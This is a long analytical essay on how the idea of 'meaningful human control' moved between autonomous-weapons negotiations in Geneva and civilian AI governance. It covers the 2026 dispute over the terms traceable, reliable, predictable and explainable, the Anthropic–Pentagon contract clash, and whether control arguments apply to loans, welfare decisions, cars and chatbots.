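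Neither the phrase "issues of control" at Bletchley nor the word "controls" in the accord has to be explained by military usage. The first was linked to "alignment", a term from AI research, and the second appeared alongside references to auditors and board committees.

Some people were involved in both the scientists' dialogues and the weapons debate. Max Tegmark, who signed the Shanghai statement, is president of the Future of Life Institute, which had funded Roff's study of meaningful human control. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who signed the Beijing red lines, came closest to using the phrase itself. A slide in Zeng's *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* lists "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control" as a red line. The Beijing statement doesn't contain those words, and the slide doesn't attribute them to anyone in the weapons debate. Zeng may have taken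 the wording from the talks on weapons, but by then it had also been in civilian documents for years.

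## How civilian AI terms and company rules entered the weapons debate

Terms from AI governance also entered the weapons talks. In the rolling text of 5 June 2026, states were asked to ensure that autonomous weapons are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four terms familiar from guides to trustworthy AI. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compared that text with the final report published on 14 September and found that none of the four terms remained in the report.

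Civilian AI guidance also uses the terms "traceability" and "explainability". *Ethical and legal issues*, a page from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, follows the EU's 2019 guidelines in asking developers to document their data, labelling and algorithms so that people can find out why a system made a mistake. It calls this traceability and treats explainability as a related principle.

Roff and Moyes had already used "predictable" and "reliable" in the weapons debate in 2016, but "traceable" and "explainable" are more distinctive. The British delegate told the Group on 2 September that such words are "widely used technical terms" found in national and multilateral statements on responsible use, according to a United Nations transcript. The next day, a delegate from the University of Nottingham said that specialists and regulators in AI and robotics already knew all four. These remarks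 are better evidence of borrowing than similar wording alone, although neither speaker named a particular document. Some of the words may have come through military policy, since the Pentagon's 2020 principles for military AI included "traceable" and "reliable".

### What the four terms would require of a weapon

The Nottingham delegate defined each term, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September. A loitering munition might use a camera and software trained on photographs to hunt for military trucks. If the software had learned from trucks covered in snow, it might attack a civilian lorry under a white sheet, according to 한겨레21.

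| Term | Definition proposed in Geneva | What it would require of this munition |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | People can record, keep and reconstruct its inputs, outputs and behaviour | It transmits the image and score behind each strike before it explodes |
| Reliable | The probability that it functions correctly and has the anticipated effects | Tests show how often it attacks military trucks and leaves other vehicles alone |
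| Predictable | People can reliably anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions | The crew know before launch how it reacts to snow, fog and white sheets |
| Explainable | People can understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions | Someone can work out that it responds to whiteness rather than to the shape of a truck |

A weapon can have one of these properties without the others. If the munition identifies vehicles correctly in 99 of 100 tests, it is fairly reliable, but its next mistake is hard to predict if nobody knows what caused the first. If it attacks every white lorry it detects, it is predictable but dangerous. Investigators with a complete log might learn which lorry it selected but not why.

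How Harpy matches radar signals is easier to explain, and its crew can predict its behaviour but not always its effects. The difference between behaviour and effects mattered in Geneva because In den Bosch, the Group's chair, had suggested in August that both a weapon's operation and its effects should be predictable.

### The case for the clause

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four terms on 2 September. The draft already asked people to judge from a weapon's anticipated effects whether using it would be lawful. Pakistan's delegate argued that they can do so only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave, and that their judgement is worth little if the weapon then behaves inconsistently. Traceability and explainability matter afterwards, when investigators must establish what happened and who was responsible. The four terms were therefore the "load-bearing connection" between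 control and accountability, in the words of the United Nations transcript.

Italy added that explainability is also useful before an attack, because developers and users who understand how a system reaches its results can look for bias and correct it. Such a check might expose the problem with white lorries before the munition entered service. But Italy acknowledged that there was no consensus on the terms and said it would be flexible about the wording.

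The ICRC called the terms "bridging concepts" that help users comply with humanitarian law. In its August working paper, it had linked the clause to the ban on indiscriminate attacks, since an attacker who cannot anticipate or limit a weapon's effects may be unable to confine them to military targets. Ireland and the ICRC also pointed out that the CCW's amended protocol on mines goes beyond general principles and sets specific rules for particular devices. The protocol was therefore a precedent for putting engineering requirements into a CCW instrument.

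### Too vague or too strict?

Russia objected that it was unclear what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them, though it offered to work on definitions. India would accept "predictable" and "reliable", but said that "traceable" and "explainable" were not terms of humanitarian law and that nobody really knew what they would require of a weapon's designers. China wanted to keep only "reliable", to avoid interfering in countries' domestic affairs.

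The Nottingham definitions partly answered the complaint about vagueness, but no state took them up when the meeting reached the clause later that afternoon. They also left open who has to understand the weapon. An engineer with a laboratory and a month to study a strike might be able to explain it when the commander could not. The United Kingdom had suggested a more practical test, that the system be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use.

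The word "traceable" caused a different misunderstanding. The British delegate explained that in AI it means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind an output, and that it generally doesn't refer to tracing a weapon to an accountable decision-maker. The second meaning is close to the Delft philosophers' tracing condition. Complete records of a munition's calculations would not prevent its maker, its commander and the ministry that bought it from all denying responsibility for the strike.

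Israel argued that the clause's requirement of predictable effects might imply more certainty than humanitarian law requires, because unexpected things often happen in battle. Türkiye objected more narrowly that In den Bosch's August suggestions had removed "adequately" from before "predictable and reliable". Its delegate warned that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems".

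Türkiye asked to keep the idea of predictability but qualify it with "adequately" or a similar word. France, Australia and Singapore also supported a qualifier. Pakistan's delegate replied on 3 September, "We are not seeking absolute predictability", and said Pakistan was open to a qualifier. A compromise was available, at least on this point. "Adequately" would have left the required level of predictability undefined, but states could still have discussed whether a particular weapon met it.

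The United States made a more basic objection, that humanitarian law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It would accept testing to assess reliability if the text tied this to the rules on attacks, but had serious concerns about the rest of the clause. Norway answered that the clause only set out what states "should" do, and was meant to propose practical measures rather than repeat existing law.

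India and Türkiye accepted separate paragraphs on bias in data sets and AI models, although that language is just as familiar from civilian AI, so the four terms' civilian origin doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Perhaps it helped that those paragraphs asked only for measures to reduce a known risk, whereas the clause on the four terms described properties that a weapon should have.

### How the clause disappeared

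In den Bosch's revised draft of 3 September removed "explainable", kept "predictable" and "traceable", and restored "adequately" before "reliable". Britain had suggested almost the reverse, keeping explainability and dropping traceability. In den Bosch said that morning, according to the United Nations transcript, that he had tried to clarify what the concepts required because they held "great importance for a large number of delegations".

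The compromise did not last. The United States said it would prefer to delete the clause, and Israel agreed. Pakistan, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium, Panama and Peru wanted to keep the remaining terms, and several regretted the loss of "explainable". In den Bosch set the clause aside for further work, and the Group adopted its report without any of the four terms. The clause had been discussed for years, but GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had opened with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

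The Group also dropped a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It also removed a provision for reviewing weapons after changes to the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Such reviews matter particularly for software, because an update can change what a munition attacks without visibly changing the munition. Moon A-young, who heads the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and watched the talks in Geneva, told 한겨레21 that losing the four terms would make it harder to trace what had gone wrong after an accident.

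According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". A state that wants strict rules could argue that nobody can understand the truck hunter's effects without knowing what makes it attack. A more reluctant state could reply that a manual and test results are enough, a position that the deleted clause would have made harder to defend.

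### Anthropic's refusal

The Geneva drafts set out what states should do, but states increasingly depend on private companies for military software. On 2 September, the observer group IHLYI told delegates that technology companies and data providers can affect how reliable these weapons are. It asked the Group to consider how states can oversee such companies, but proposed no new duties for the companies. Earlier that year, Anthropic had tried to impose a limit on a customer.

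Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon sought the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power them.

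The words "entirely" and "yet" both limit this refusal. A weapon with a nominal supervisor does not take humans out of the loop entirely, so it might fall outside the exception. "Yet" ties the refusal to the models' current reliability, so the argument weakens as they improve. Article 36, by contrast, holds that even a perfectly accurate weapon needs meaningful human control.

On 27 February Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The terms OpenAI published allow all lawful uses but bar its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

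Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control, so OpenAI's clause, read literally, may forbid nothing that the directive allows. On a more generous reading, the clause turns the Pentagon's policy into a contractual promise, which gives OpenAI grounds to object if the Pentagon breaks it. OpenAI also said the agreement refers to the policies in force when it was made, so a later change to the directive would not loosen the limit.

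Anthropic's exception was stricter than the directive because it would have barred the Pentagon from using the company's models in a fully autonomous weapon even after senior officials had approved the weapon.

### Who should decide what the product is used for?

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not set military policy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily overrule a company's terms of use. A commander also needs to be able to count on a system being available during an operation without asking the supplier whether a particular use is acceptable. Pentagon officials said they had no plans to use Anthropic's models in weapons without human involvement, and that existing law and policy already set the necessary limits.

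Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions, but claimed the right to refuse uses for which its product was not safe. Manufacturers routinely set such limits. An aircraft engine maker, for example, can specify the temperatures at which its engine works without being accused of making military decisions. Anthropic also knew in detail how its models failed, and an army that ignored a warning about those failures could endanger its own soldiers as well as civilians.

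The comparison with an engine is a better argument for letting Anthropic warn the Pentagon than for giving it a veto. If the models were unreliable, the tests required by Directive 3000.09 should have revealed it, and the Pentagon could have rejected the models itself. Anthropic's exception mattered only if the tests were poor or officials ignored the results, and in those cases there would be little reason to trust the Pentagon's assurance that its own policy was sufficient. The two sides agreed that reliability was important but disagreed about who should have the final say on it.

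The courts first considered how the government may treat a company that refuses its demands. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising the Pentagon in public. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop using Anthropic's models. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither interim ruling gave Anthropic a right to keep both the contract and its limits on use.

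### How strong is a company's limit?

A contract can forbid a specific military customer to use a specific product in an autonomous weapon, which the Geneva talks have not done. It does not need the consent of 128 states and can take effect as soon as both sides sign. The supplier may be able to withhold the product if the customer breaks the terms, and no CCW text gives anyone comparable power over a government.

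But the limit applies to Anthropic's product, not to the weapon. If Anthropic refuses, the Pentagon can buy a model from another company, write its own software or use a weapon that needs no advanced AI, such as Harpy. A supplier may also struggle to detect a breach of its terms on a classified network.

A company can also usually change its general policy alone, whereas changing a signed contract normally requires the customer's agreement. The people a weapon might strike have no say in either case. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. After employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

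## Should one idea of control cover weapons and civilian AI?

People who want meaningful human control of civilian AI usually point to something it has in common with autonomous weapons. Their argument has three steps:

1. People must control weapons because weapons have some feature, F.
2. Civilian AI has F too.
3. So people must control civilian AI in the same way.

Christof Heyns, the UN rapporteur who opposed police use of autonomous force, argued in 2017 that meaningful human control should be a guiding principle for AI generally, according to *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025).

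The third step doesn't follow from the other two alone. Civilian AI might have F in a milder form, or something other than human control might deal with F. For example, bicycles can crash, as aeroplanes can, but cyclists don't need anything like a pilot's licence.

Wood quotes a more cautious version by Tsamados and colleagues (2024), who suggest that a way of controlling AI that is acceptable in war "may be at least equally acceptable" in fields that are no riskier, such as healthcare. This claims only that the military standard is enough, so a hospital that met it might be doing far more than necessary. Even the cautious version can fail, because fields differ in more than risk. A commander with full control over a strike doesn't owe an enemy soldier an explanation or an appeal, but someone refused a benefit can reasonably expect both.

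### What is the control for?

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher, thinks that calls for meaningful human control too often leave out its purpose. Her earlier work distinguished five purposes: safety, responsibility, dignity, the consent of the people affected, and public trust in an institution. Each suggests a different place for the human. If the purpose is safety, the person belongs wherever tests show that they prevent the most harm. If it is dignity, a person may have to take the last step before a death. If it is only trust, the appearance of control may be enough. *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) makes the related point that people can exert control over weapons in various ways, and that policymakers need a careful taxonomy of them.

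The approach that Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) applied to weapons can also be used to test the transfer argument. If an objection to autonomous weapons doesn't apply to a civilian system, the kind of control that addresses it has no purpose there.

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) contains four candidates for F: responsibility, dignity, legal judgement and predictable effects. It defines ethically adequate control as control that "preserves human agency and upholds moral responsibility in decisions to use force". It also requires a close connection between the user's intention and the consequences of a specific attack. The ICRC saw parallels with aircraft autopilots, driver-assistance systems and automated trading, but it demanded control only over the use of force.

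The report followed a meeting of experts in Geneva in August 2017. One of them, Raja Chatila, later joined the European Commission's expert group on AI. So at least one member of the Commission's group had discussed human control of weapons before the group wrote its 2019 guidelines. This is better evidence of a link than his appearance at a hearing in 2021.

### Does a fatal car crash leave the same responsibility gap?

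Suppose a trained commander with good information launches a well-tested autonomous weapon, and it unexpectedly kills a group of civilians. Human Rights Watch argued that a duty of meaningful human control would prevent a responsibility gap. Crootof (2016) disagrees in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*. International criminal law requires wilful wrongdoing, and nobody here acted wilfully, so a court could identify the person in control but not convict them.

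When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian despite careful testing, the death may not lead to a conviction either, but the victim's family can sue. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, may require only a fairly simple causal connection. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention as well. A court can therefore order a driver or manufacturer to pay without finding that anyone meant harm.

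Civil liability has its own problems. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article, argues that contracts limiting liability, among other things, distance AI companies from the harm they cause and make it harder for victims to recover money. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that American judges regularly blame the human in the loop for accidents involving robots. They use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame without having had real power over the outcome. So the danger after a car crash is often that the wrong person will pay, rather than that nobody will.

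The wrong person can take the blame in the armed forces too. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed some safeguards. Manual mode gave people more control in one sense, but they didn't understand what they were controlling. The navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that, to avoid such scapegoating, the law should assign responsibility according to how effective each arrangement of people and machines is.

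A strike also differs from a crash because somebody intended to use force. The ICRC distinguishes between explaining an attack and justifying it. Sensor records may show that a weapon killed people because they matched its target description, but that doesn't justify killing them. In a crash, nobody intended the car to hit anyone, so no decision to kill needs justifying, although the manufacturer may have to justify putting the car on the road.

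The premise about responsibility therefore holds in part. It can be unclear who should answer for either death, but civil law already fills much of the gap after a crash. For weapons, Crootof proposes an international system of "war torts", which would compensate victims without proof of a crime. This would extend an idea from civilian law to weapons, the reverse of the transfer Heyns wanted.

### Is a machine's refusal of a loan like being killed by one?

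The ICRC reports the view that it matters *how* a person is killed, as well as whether. It quotes Heyns's complaint that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", which cannot consider whether there is an alternative to force. Heyns (2017) argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out fully autonomous force even where other human-rights considerations might favour it.

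Many people seem to share the intuition about killing. In a 2011 survey cited by the ICRC, 81% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 53% who opposed remotely controlled drones. The ICRC warns that polls don't settle ethical questions, but the difference suggests people objected to more than being attacked from a distance.

It is less clear that a bank's software offends dignity in the same way. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a strong and a weak version of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a decision is more humane simply because a human takes part in it. In the weak version, the person matters because they do something useful, such as considering unusual circumstances or letting the applicant challenge the result.

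The strong version of the dignity argument rules out too much when applied to loans. A bank clerk who applies a lending formula also reduces the applicant to an income, a list of debts and a payment history. If that violates dignity, so did many refusals before banks had computers, and having a clerk read out the computer's answer would not remove the violation.

The weak version is more convincing. A loan applicant who missed three payments while in hospital should be able to explain this to a person. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* makes a similar point about hiring, where a candidate whom an algorithm has misjudged wants the "dignified consideration" that every job seeker deserves. But a bank can hear the applicant's explanation after the software has refused the loan, because it can reverse the refusal.

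Some evidence also suggests that people care more about other things. In a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman found that people considered decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved in them. But it mattered far more whether the data had been gathered for that decision or bought from a third party. A bank that added a human reviewer but kept buying data might not satisfy its applicants.

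The premise about dignity does not justify applying the same control to loans as to lethal force. It supports a right to be heard, but not a rule that a person must make every decision. The premise is stronger for a few civilian decisions that are very serious or hard to reverse, such as whether to withdraw life support.

### Do welfare and employment law require a judgement in every case?

Humanitarian law requires people to judge each attack, but some welfare decisions depend only on a fact. If a pension starts at a certain age, a computer can check the claimant's date of birth without human judgment. Deciding whether a claimant committed fraud does require judgment, because a false statement may have been an honest mistake.

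Michigan's unemployment agency automated this harder decision. Its system, MIDAS, flagged people for suspected fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that they often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

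However, 44% of the findings were wrong even when a person had reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the figures don't show how many errors the reviewers prevented, but the reviewers still missed many. Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm is weak at a task, add a person who is supposed to be good at it, and overlook the new problems that arise when the two work together.

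Employment law is similarly mixed. Checking whether an employer paid the minimum wage is mostly arithmetic, but British law on unfair dismissal requires judging whether the employer acted reasonably in dismissing a particular employee. Software that dismisses everyone with a low productivity score can't apply that test if it has no record that one of them was ill.

The premise about legal judgement therefore holds for some rules and not others, so "welfare" or "employment" is too broad a category for deciding where human control is necessary. An agency should not take someone's wages if that could make them lose their home, even if it can correct the decision later.

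### What would limits on time and place mean for a chatbot?

Limits on time and area make an autonomous weapon's effects easier to predict, because less can change on the ground before it attacks.

Carmakers' limits on roads and weather work for much the same reason, so the premise holds for cars. The ICRC's warning that tests lose their value if a system keeps learning afterwards also applies to cars.

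Such limits are much harder to apply to a chatbot that gives medical advice. If it recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, the advice is equally dangerous whenever and wherever it is given. The effects depend on what the user does next. One model may also answer millions of people, so the same mistake can spread widely before anyone notices it.

Other limits come closer to what a military commander needs. If a chatbot books travel, its operator can restrict which accounts it can use, cap its spending at €500 and require a person to check after ten bookings. The restriction on accounts is rather like an area of operation, and the ten-booking limit is like a time limit. These limits make the worst outcome fairly predictable. A chatbot that only talks has no comparable limits on its effects, although its developer can test its answers and block some subjects.

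The need for predictable effects carries over from weapons to chatbots, but limits on time and place mostly don't. Predictability doesn't remove the other objections to a weapon, but it may be all that anyone wants from a spam filter. Few people would insist that a human read every message the filter blocks.

### Which humans, and what should they do?

The philosopher Scott Robbins examines each word in "meaningful human control" and finds many possible meanings. The human could be the designer, the operator, the government or the person affected by the system. They could control the system's training data, inputs or outputs, or whether anyone uses AI for the task.

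Wood, citing Robbins, replies that the debate still rests on a common understanding that what matters is the relation between people and what the machine does, rather than which people are involved. This is a fair description of the weapons debate, where nobody proposes to give the target any control. It fits civilian AI less well, because patients and job applicants often want some control themselves. A hospital could give its doctors complete control over a diagnostic program and still leave patients unable to refuse its use.

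Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers should decide what the human is there to do. They list nine possible roles:

- correcting errors and bias;
- taking over in an emergency;
- giving reasons for decisions;
- protecting dignity;
- being accountable;
- standing in as proof that somebody has done something about the risks;
- slowing the process down;
- keeping a job;
- connecting the system with its users.

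Some roles conflict. A benefits official who examines every file may catch more mistakes but make claimants wait longer for their money. Crootof and colleagues deliberately don't say whether a human or an algorithm should make any given decision, but they object to lawmakers adding a human without knowing why.

Some recent writers would replace the terms "control" or "the loop" even for military systems. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the Pentagon to ask how far people retain control over a process or system, instead of whether a human is in or on the loop. That question could apply equally well to a hospital, but it leaves out the individual attack, which mattered most to Article 36. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues for "command", partly because it seems paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them so that people can control them. But those restrictions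 may be what allows a commander to predict what a robot will do.

It is also not obvious that the argument extends to all military AI. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) first argues about autonomous weapons, then treats the extension to other military AI as a separate question. Software that recommends targets to an officer is closer to a weapon than loan software is, but it also needs its own argument.

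*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, distinguishes how lethal a military system is from how much decision-making people delegate to it. Meaningful human control matters most when both are high. A loan program may be as automated as any weapon, but it isn't lethal. This helps explain why the four tests give different results. Concerns that come from automation, such as unpredictable effects, tend to carry over to civilian AI, while those that come from killing mostly do not.

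### Can a phrase made for diplomacy become good law?

Any transfer of the concept from weapons to civilian AI faces an objection. The openness that Roff and Moyes valued in the word "meaningful" is useful in negotiations, but a bank that could be fined needs to know in advance what the law requires.

Crootof shows that states could interpret meaningful human control very differently. One might require a person in the loop, another might accept a person on the loop, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient control. A bank could choose among the same three options for its loan software. The United States has argued that focusing on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges", according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025).

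Longer definitions don't necessarily help. Crootof notes that if a rule calls for "informed decisions" and "proper training", states will argue about those words instead. Numerical definitions can have the same problem. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns meaningful human control into a weighted score for how well a state can understand, predict, override and audit a system, and whether it has time to intervene. In one example, the minimum score is 0.875 if the most civilian-looking target is 85% likely to be civilian, and 0.98 if it is certainly civilian. But the paper found no published evidence for how to weight the five factors, so the scores are less exact than they look.

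Defenders of the phrase can reply that the law contains many open terms. Nobody can list in advance everything that "reasonable" care requires of a driver, but courts have given the word content case by case. Judges in Amsterdam and Luxembourg have begun doing the same for automated decisions, by asking what human reviewers were able to do and how strongly lenders relied on a score.

Crootof similarly defends vague terms in weapons law, because they can rule out extreme cases immediately and become more precise through state practice. One example is the ban on weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". Campaigners said that this already covered anti-personnel landmines, while the United States said that self-deactivating mines could be lawful. The example also shows a weakness in the comparison with "reasonable", because courts often hear negligence claims but rarely rule on weapons. A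 disagreement about a weapon can therefore last for decades. For this reason, "meaningful human control" might work better in civilian law than in weapons law, where the phrase began.

To limit the damage from vagueness, Crootof proposes, as a floor, that no interpretation of meaningful human control should weaken the existing rules that protect civilians and soldiers. For example, an interpretation should not push a commander to send a piloted bomber, just because a human is on board, when a guided missile would put fewer people at risk. A civilian version could bar hospitals from adding a human check that makes diagnoses worse. The floor rules out bad interpretations, but it doesn't settle how much control is enough.

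Courts would probably also interpret the phrase differently in each field. They would look at reaction times and driver warnings in a case about a car, but at the reasons given for a decision and the chance to appeal it in a case about benefits. African states told the Group of Governmental Experts that the name doesn't matter, because "what matters is the substance and standards of that control" (quoted in ESIL's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required by International Law?*). Lawmakers can borrow the name for civilian AI, but they will have to work out most of the standards themselves.
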